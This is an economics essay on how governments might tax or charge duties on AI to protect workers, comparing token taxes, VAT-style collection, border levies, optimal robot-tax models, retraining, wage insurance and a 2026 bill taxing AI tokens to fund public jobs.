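Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing the tokens by which AI companies usually bill. Tom Steyer proposed a similar tax while running for governor of California, at "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objects that nobody can say what one token is when digital things can be divided and rearranged endlessly. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

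He is right that tokens have no fixed meaning, but the difficulty is narrower than he suggests. Each AI company knows how many tokens it has sold, because it charges for them. But companies divide text differently, so the same page might count as 500 tokens at one company and 650 at another. A company that owed tax on each token could redesign its system to use fewer, larger ones.

A more serious problem with using a token tax to protect work is that it taxes all tokens at the same rate. The 10,000-word manual comes to about 13,000 tokens. Raising the price of its AI translation from $200 to the human price of $1,000 would take a tax of about 6 cents a token. At that rate, a 300-word recipe from a chatbot would cost about $24. A tax of a tenth of a cent a token would add only $13 to the price of the manual, but it would add $1,000 to the price of a million tokens that now sell for $30.

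Taxing the sale price avoids the need to define a token, but the result depends heavily on which sale the government taxes. A 400% duty on a finished foreign translation adds $800 to the $200 price. If a domestic company buys the tokens from abroad for 39 cents and turns them into a translation at home, the same duty adds $1.56. Importers of goods can similarly reduce duties by bringing in parts and assembling them inside the country. To prevent this, the government would have to tax the domestic company's sales too, which would be a domestic tax on AI translation rather than a duty.

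AI is also hard to value when it is bundled with other products. If a company sells office software for $30 a month with AI and $20 without, officials can treat $10 as the price of the AI. Once it stops selling the version without AI, they have to guess. Free services have no price. Officials could use the cost of the computing instead, but they would have to rely mainly on the AI company's accounts, and the cost falls as its chips improve.

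Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, would rather extend value-added tax (VAT) to digital services it doesn't yet cover. This would be easier to run than a new tax on AI and could raise a lot of money. But human translators charge VAT too, so extending it would do little to change the price difference between their work and AI's.

### Collecting from foreign sellers

VAT is more useful as a model for collection. About 170 countries charge it, and many require foreign companies to charge it on digital services. A non-EU company that sells subscriptions to EU consumers charges VAT at the rate of each customer's country. It can register in one member state and file a single quarterly return there, and that state passes the money on to the customers' countries. The seller works out where customers live from evidence such as their billing address, bank and internet connection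 location.

Collecting VAT from foreign sellers is much easier than charging a customs duty. Customs officers would need to know the country of origin, which is hard to define when an American company's Irish subsidiary sells answers that a computer in Finland produces. VAT depends on where the customer is. It also replaces millions of border declarations with a few returns from large companies, which have reputations and local assets to lose. Some countries can also reach sellers who don't register. Argentina, for instance, has card companies collect VAT on payments to foreign digital services.

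Enforcement would be weakest for business customers. When a European firm buys a foreign digital service, the seller normally charges no VAT and the firm reports the tax itself. Most firms have little reason to cheat, because they can deduct the same amount on the same return. An AI duty would protect people only if firms couldn't deduct it, which would give them a reason to hide their purchases. Governments would therefore do better to make AI companies charge business customers the duty directly. A firm could still buy its subscription through a branch abroad, and checking for this would take auditors, whom many developing countries lack.

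### Models that run on the buyer's own computers

Many capable AI models are free to download and run, and a percentage duty on a free download is zero. A fixed charge of, say, $1,000 per download would not work much better, because one legal copy can produce any number of translations and people can share it privately.

A government could tax domestic companies that host these models for others, since their invoices record the sales. It could also tax the chips, which customs can count because they are physical goods, but scientists and video-game players who buy the same chips would pay the same duty. The remaining option is to ask users to report their own use. American states already do this for goods that residents buy elsewhere without paying sales tax, and few people comply. A bank running a model for 10,000 employees would show up in electricity bills and equipment records, but a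 freelancer running one on a powerful laptop would not.

The higher the duty, the more firms would switch to running free AI models on their own computers. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for a foreign AI translation service and could run a free model for $1.5 million, including equipment and staff. A 30% duty raises the cost of the service to $1.3 million, so the firm keeps the service and pays the duty. A 400% duty raises it to $5 million, so the firm switches, the government collects nothing, and the firm's translators are no better off. In this example the firm switches at any rate above 50%, and that threshold will fall as free models improve and get cheaper to run.

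### Charging imports for how they were made

The EU's carbon border levy is the most developed attempt to charge importers for how their goods are made. Since January 2026 it has applied to goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers must buy certificates for the greenhouse gases released in production, at a price tied to what European factories pay for their emissions. If the exporter has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer owes less. If there are no verified figures for the factory, officials use a default value meant to be high enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. The first certificates go on sale in February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the payments will work.

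An AI version would begin with a domestic tax, perhaps $3 on every robot-sewn shirt. Importers would pay the same $3 unless the foreign factory proved that people had sewn the shirts. Charging the tax by default is the most useful part of the European design, because officials wouldn't have to prove how a distant factory works.

Officials could check some of the factory's evidence. The North American agreement already requires a share of each car's content to come from plants that pay workers at least $16 an hour on average, so customs services have some experience of auditing foreign payrolls. Officials could also compare a factory's staff with its output. If a person can sew 20 shirts a day, 50 people can sew 250,000 in a working year, so a factory with 50 workers that ships a million is using robots or buying from somebody else. The White House report describes plans for an American customs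 system that would use AI to make a similar comparison between shipments and factories' capacity.

But automation has no standard unit comparable to the tonne of carbon. People already sew most shirts with electric machines, so lawmakers would have to specify how much of the work a machine may do before the duty applies. Exporters could also send human-sewn shirts to the country with the duty and robot-sewn ones everywhere else, without hiring more tailors. Steelmakers can respond to the carbon levy in the same way, by sending Europe their cleanest steel.

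The Center for American Progress proposes charging duties on finished goods that contain parts already subject to trade remedies. For services, the equivalent would be to tax the AI work in an imported translation, design or set of accounts, which brings back the problem of detection. The customer receives only a file. If the foreign agency says its staff did the work, officials cannot settle the matter by comparing payroll with output, because one translator using AI can honestly produce a great deal.

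### Moving the work abroad

An AI company gains little by moving its data centre if the tax depends on where its customers are. But its customers can move their work abroad. Suppose a publisher spends $100,000 a year on AI for its design department, and a 400% tax raises the cost to $500,000. If a subsidiary in an untaxed country uses the same AI and sells the publisher finished covers for $150,000, the publisher saves $350,000. Any remaining designers at home may lose their jobs as well, so the tax could do more harm than good.

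Work that depends on AI may move abroad more easily than factory work, because the company doesn't need to find trained staff in the new country. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, Kranz (2026) warns that taxing or regulating AI in one country may push production to less strict ones if AI comes to do most of the work. He proposes that governments set a target for domestic production instead of a tariff rate. Importers would need a certificate for each unit, and exporters would earn certificates they could sell. If foreign production became cheaper, demand for certificates would raise their price, so the protection would adjust without new negotiations.

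This solves a problem with fixed duties, which can quickly become too low as AI prices fall. But Kranz's guarantee that a country will meet its target holds only if officials measure imports and exports correctly, which is difficult for AI services. His targets also protect production within a country, whether people or robots do it. Counting only human work towards the target would require the same classification that is hard to make for the edited manual.

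Cooperation between countries would help more. If the publisher's subsidiary had to pay a similar AI tax where it operated, moving would save little. Neighbouring countries with similar taxes could give credit for tax paid in the others, as the EU does for carbon prices. Countries would still gain business by staying out of the group.

### Which duties a government could enforce

The ranking below assumes a duty that applies only to automated output. A duty on every imported shirt would be easier to collect than any option in the ranking, but it would also harm human tailors abroad.

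| Rank | Situation | Best point of collection | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign AI services | The AI company, through a return like the one for VAT | Running a free model, or buying finished work from abroad |
| 2 | Domestic use of domestic AI | The AI company's sales, plus large firms that run their own models | Unreported use on private computers |
| 3 | Imported goods from automated factories | The importer, who pays unless the factory proves that people did the work | False records, or sending only human-made goods to the taxing country |

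The first two rank close together. A domestic AI company's sales are easier to check than a foreign one's, because tax officials can inspect its accounts. Domestic use ranks second because much of it involves no sale, and it would be harder for inspectors to spot than India's power looms. Goods come last because the evidence is in factories abroad, which officials need another government's permission to inspect.

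How firms respond to a duty could depend on its rate. At 10% or 20%, most would probably keep their foreign AI subscriptions and pay the duty. At several hundred per cent, the largest buyers would be the first to cancel, since they can best afford their own computers and foreign subsidiaries. The duty would then fall mainly on small firms and freelancers, including translators who use AI themselves.

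## How large should a duty be, and would other tools protect workers at lower cost?

In the earlier translation example, a duty of about 400% would be needed to make AI cost as much as a person. Buyers would then pay much more for AI translation, even if nobody evaded the duty. Economists usually judge such measures by the targeting principle, which holds that a policy costs least when it acts directly on the problem. If the problem is that translators have lost income, the direct remedy is to give them money.

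Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year for work that AI would do for $12,000. A duty that keeps her clients from switching to AI then costs them $48,000 a year. If she could earn $30,000 in another job, the duty raises her income by only $30,000. The government could instead let her clients use AI and pay her $30,000 a year on top of her new wage. Her income would be the same, and the total cost to everyone else would be $18,000 lower. Raising the money through other taxes does some harm, for example by discouraging work, but that harm would have to exceed 60 cents per dollar raised before the duty became cheaper.

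But if nobody will hire her for anything else, replacing her income takes the full $60,000, while the duty still costs her clients $48,000. The duty is cheaper by $12,000, the amount AI would have charged for the translations she keeps producing, though a direct payment would also give her free time. The argument for paying workers directly is therefore strongest while they have other work to go to.

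### A small tax on robots and a tiny one on imports

A government can't easily tell which workers a machine has hurt. It can see what people earn, but it normally has to tax everyone with the same income at the same rate. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2018; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023) works out the best tax on a new technology under that restriction. It treats robots and imports in one framework because both change what domestic workers can earn. If the government could tax each kind of worker separately, the best tax on robots or imports would be zero. Since it can't, a tax on the technology can help by narrowing pay gaps before income tax applies.

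They derive three formulas. The one they use for their estimates adds up the following product across all wage levels:

t = sum of τ × (E ÷ M) × ε ÷ (1 + ε) × g

- **t** is the tax rate on robots or imports.
- **τ** is the income tax rate on an extra dollar of pay at that wage level.
- **E ÷ M** is the total earnings of people at that level, divided by the country's total spending on robots or imports.
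- **ε** is how readily people change the amount they work. If it is 0.3, a 1% rise in the reward for working leads to 0.3% more work.
- **g** is the percentage by which the pay gap between people at that level and those just above them widens when the number of robots rises by 1%.

An extra robot widens pay gaps. If the government offsets this through the income tax, people work less and the government loses revenue. The robot tax charges the robot's buyer for that loss, so this formula gives a robot tax of zero in a country with no income tax. The formula needs no separate judgement about how much to favour the poor, because it assumes the existing income tax reflects how much redistribution the government wants. A government that considered its income tax too weak could have reasons for a robot tax that this formula leaves out.

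Costinot and Werning use evidence on industrial robots in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 to calculate a robot tax of 1% if ε is 0.1, 2.7% if it is 0.3 and 3.7% if it is 0.5. For Chinese imports, the same values give taxes of 0.03%, 0.08% and 0.11%. Robots and Chinese imports had similar effects on wages, but the United States spent far less on robots, so each dollar spent on them did much more to widen pay gaps. Workers' total earnings were about 245 times spending on robots but only 26 times spending on Chinese imports. Werning told Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

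Costinot and Werning give an example in which the best tax on machines falls as the machines improve, even though the government cares only about the worst-off and cheaper machines keep increasing inequality. The tax depends on how much harm one more machine does, not on the total harm from all machines. If the first million robots widen the pay gap by 10% and the next million by 2%, inequality is higher after the second million, but there is less to gain from discouraging the next robot. The result comes from a simple model economy, so the best tax may not always fall as machines improve.

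Costinot and Werning also apply the targeting principle to import duties. Wages depend on what domestic firms produce. A government that can tax or subsidise that production should do so and leave imports untaxed, because a duty also raises prices for consumers. For tailors, this would mean subsidising the shirts they sew.

### What AI could change

The industrial robots in these estimates mostly replaced factory workers on modest pay, whereas the people most exposed to AI earn more than average. If AI lowers high salaries towards the middle, g becomes negative and the formula implies a subsidy for AI, which would do little for an accountant who has lost her job. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers’ Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, also allow for AI narrowing pay gaps, and find that taxing it becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual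 ones.

The scale is different too. The United States had about 1.2 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2007, and evidence about so few robots may have little bearing on a technology that most offices use. The framework also assumes that anyone can find work at some wage, so it leaves out people whom nobody will hire.

Costinot and Werning also make a less obvious assumption that matters more for protecting livelihoods. They judge a policy by how well-being is spread across the population, regardless of who has it. If an illustrator falls from a comfortable income to a poor one and a stranger makes the opposite move, their measure does not change. The case for trade defence depends on the idea that losing a livelihood is worse than never having had it. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the research group Equitable Growth, makes the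 same point, describing a distinct harm in gaining a job or status and then losing it. A government that accepted this would want a higher tax than the formula gives, though nobody has worked out how much higher.

### Higher taxes while today's workers remain

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, reach somewhat higher rates by accounting for workers' ages. In their model, people make a permanent choice before starting their careers between routine work, which robots can do, and non-routine work, which robots make more productive. As robots get cheaper, the best tax on them is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It falls to zero once the workers who chose before automation have retired.

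Older routine workers can't retrain in this model, so helping them doesn't encourage anyone to choose routine work. The tax is temporary because promising the same help to future routine workers would lead more young people into jobs that robots would soon do. But the promise to end the tax is hard to keep. In every later decade, some people will have already chosen routine work, and the government will be tempted to help them too, so the tax could last as long as the textile quotas did.

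The table applies these rates to the $200 AI translation of a 10,000-word manual.

| Basis for the tax | Rate | Added to the $200 price |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning, Chinese imports | 0.03% to 0.11% | 6 to 22 cents |
| Costinot and Werning, robots | 1% to 3.7% | $2 to $7.40 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade | 7% | $14 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, third decade | 1% | $2 |
| Matching the human price | 400% | $800 |

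None of these models was built for AI translation, but even their highest tax rate would leave AI at about a fifth of the human price. The taxes slightly reduce the use of machines and the pay gaps that machines cause, but they are too small to keep clients from switching to AI.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the tax can end because young people have a safe occupation to choose. A student who avoids translation in 2026 and trains as an accountant may find in 2032 that AI can do accounting too. If that keeps happening, every generation will include people who chose badly through no fault of their own, and the argument for ending the tax weakens.

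Other economists argue for slowing automation down. According to Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026), Beraja and Zorzi show that automation can be too fast when displaced workers take a long time to move into new jobs and can't borrow in the meantime. A displaced clerk might easily repay a loan once she has retrained as a nurse, but if no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending sharply or take the first job she finds. Her employer has no reason to consider this when deciding how quickly to automate. The most direct remedy would be to lend her the money, but if the government can't or won't do that, slowing automation is a substitute.

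Levy Yeyati studies a different bottleneck, the number of retraining places. He compares two simulated economies in which AI eventually replaces the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. The retraining system can handle the peak of the slower transition. He sets the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good at 8% in the slow transition, to match American data, and finds that it rises to 26% in the fast one. By his measure of welfare, the faster transition is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%.

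In the same model, each additional person displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings by lengthening the queue. If average earnings were $60,000, that would be about $77,000, and a charge of that size would make many employers delay a layoff. Five years later, the cost falls to 0.46 years. This is a much stronger argument for intervention than the robot-tax formulas provide, but it comes from a simulation and depends on how quickly retraining can expand. More instructors and course places would shorten the queue directly. A tax that slowed AI adoption would be most useful while the government was still adding them.

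*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that when a firm replaces its staff, those workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Suppose ten equal competitors together lose $10,000 in sales when one of them automates a job. That firm loses only $1,000, so a $9,000 tax would make it take account of the whole loss. But officials would have to observe how much each firm has automated, which is difficult. The argument holds only if the displaced workers stay poor, since workers who quickly find equally good jobs keep spending.

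### What to tax, and whether to fix the rate

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept that governments will need new taxes if AI reduces what people earn from work. But they recommend taxing AI services only when consumers buy them and exempting firms that use AI to produce something else. Taxing AI as an input would discourage productive investment, and the tax would build up along the supply chain. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

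Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business purchases from the tax. That is sensible for raising revenue, but it would do little to protect workers, because a tax meant to save jobs has to fall on those purchases. Under the exemption, a person who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday would owe the tax, but a design studio that replaces two illustrators with an AI subscription would not.

Korinek and Lockwood do describe one exception in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that when redistribution is costly, taxing technologies that replace workers can encourage companies to develop ones that help them instead. The tax stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because little human work is left to assist. It would therefore have to come early, when the damage is hardest to prove.

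An early tax could also be a mistake. In an abstract on TaxProf Blog, Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell (2026) argue that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. In their model, a tax designed for either case does great harm in the other. They propose a sales tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when wages rise. An independent body would set the rate. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both cases.

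A rate that adjusts is a good idea, but much would depend on the index. Average wages could rise while translators' earnings collapsed, and the rule would then subsidise the software that replaced them. Choi and Connell also suggest linking the tax to unemployment caused by AI, but economists still struggle to separate those job losses from others. An index for each occupation would protect translators better, though the data for small occupations would be noisier and their workers would have more to gain from influencing it.

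### Paying displaced workers

In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports. In its modern form, the programme paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits while people trained. The Century Foundation, a think tank, puts the average training cost at $13,623 per participant. The $816,000 a year that each washing-machine job cost buyers could have paid to train about 60 people.

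Evaluations of the programme disagree. Equitable Growth reports that a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, largely because participants earned less while they trained. But the study followed them for only four years, during the Great Recession, and compared them with other unemployed people who may have differed in ways it couldn't measure.

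Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study has a better comparison. Officials assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more applications from the same industry than others did. Whether similar workers got help therefore depended partly on luck. Hyman found that those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short. His result deserves more weight than Mathematica's, though it may not hold for older workers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports that its measure of success for participants in general American retraining programmes falls from 0.75 among 15- to 19-year-olds to 0.50 by age 60.

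For workers aged 50 and over, Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance, which required no retraining. If a worker took a lower-paid job, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 would receive $4,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age. Being eligible for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Eligibility also raised earnings over four years by more than $18,000, or about 26%, not counting the insurance payments. People earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner, and the study found no sign that they settled for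 worse jobs. It estimated that extra tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits more than covered the cost to the government.

The results of wage insurance look unusually good, but they might not hold on a larger scale. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Hyman and colleagues warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive the subsidy. A randomized Canadian trial in the 1990s, which paid 75% of lost wages, had only modest effects. Few people used the subsidy, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), Hyman, Kovak and colleagues found that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects in Virginia.

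Wage insurance helps a translator who can find another job at lower pay, but gives nothing to one who can't find work. Freelancers would need different rules because they have no layoff date and their earnings vary from year to year.

### Why the help reached so few people

As many as 2 million Americans lost jobs to Chinese competition, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth attributes the low coverage mostly to rules designed to exclude people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. At first, workers had to show that trade agreements had caused the rise in imports and that the imports were the major cause of their job loss. Officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the Reagan administration tightened them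 again, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in the next two years. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Even successful applicants often waited months or years. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance" because it paid out only after the jobs had gone. But it may have reduced the demand for protection. Research by Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, which Equitable Growth cites, found that petitions for tariffs were less likely to come from counties where more applications to it had succeeded. That fits the idea that some people ask for tariffs because they have not been offered a better alternative.

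Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still, because employers rarely have to say why they cut staff and AI changes many jobs at once. It would probably be better to help all displaced workers. Equitable Growth favours this approach, and argues that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who loses her job to AI more help than a low-paid worker who loses his for another reason. A universal programme would cost more, but it would not have to establish why each worker lost their job, a requirement that did much to make Trade Adjustment Assistance fail.

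### The bill to tax tokens and fund jobs

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US House on August 6, would combine a tax on AI with a public jobs programme. Large AI companies would owe a percentage of the market value of the tokens their models process or a percentage of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue and rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Taxing the tokens' value instead of their number avoids part of the problem of defining a token. A company that runs a freely available model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar's office, 2026).

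The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, local governments, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in fields such as child care and housing. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, each job would have to be full-time, with health coverage and paid leave, and consist mainly of work that a person does. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

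Casar's office says the tax would also save jobs by partly offsetting the tax advantage companies get from automating. At the starting rate, that effect would be very small. If an AI company passed on the full 3%, the design studio's $6,000 subscription would cost $180 more, far too little to save its two illustrators' jobs. The rate is within the range that Costinot and Werning calculated for robots, and it has the same weakness as those rates when used to protect workers.

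The tax looks more useful as a source of money for jobs. Suppose AI companies had $200 billion in taxable revenue. A 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Employing a million people would take a 30% rate, so the number of jobs the tax could fund would depend heavily on how steeply the rate rose. The trigger is national unemployment, which would hardly move if every illustrator in the country lost her work but would jump in a recession unrelated to AI.

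The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. A rival proposal, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), would fund help for workers through AI infrastructure and avoid taxing AI use. Korinek and Lockwood would presumably object, because they argue against taxing AI's computing equipment at this stage.

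### Work that people value for itself

Compensation can replace a translator's lost earnings but not the occupation she trained for. Many people value their work for the skill it takes or because it is useful to others, as well as for the income. Casar, arguing for his bill in The American Prospect, wrote that most Americans want "the opportunity to work hard at jobs worth doing".

In the example that began this section, the duty cost $18,000 a year more than paying the translator directly. That extra cost would be worthwhile if she valued being a translator, apart from the pay, at more than $18,000 a year. Some people surely do. But if the government paid her $30,000 without requiring her to change jobs, she could keep translating at the AI price and earn another $12,000, for a total of $42,000. If she took the other job, she would have $60,000. She could decide for herself whether to give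 up the $18,000 difference to go on translating.

Korinek and Megan Juelfs make a more general version of this argument, which Korinek and Lockwood cite. If people know what their work is worth to them, the government should let them choose whether to work and support them either way. Tying support to work makes sense only if people overlook some of the benefits work brings them, such as the structure it gives their days, or if their work also benefits others, for example through social ties and political stability.

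The weak point is the assumption that she can choose. Even at two cents a word, clients may prefer software that delivers the manual in a minute. She could translate for her own pleasure, but much of what people value in work is that somebody needs it done. A duty would bring back her clients, but only because the law had made the software expensive. A public job in child care would meet a real need, but it would not be translation. Her preference would depend partly on temperament, and a government that wanted to respect such differences would have to offer more than one kind of help.
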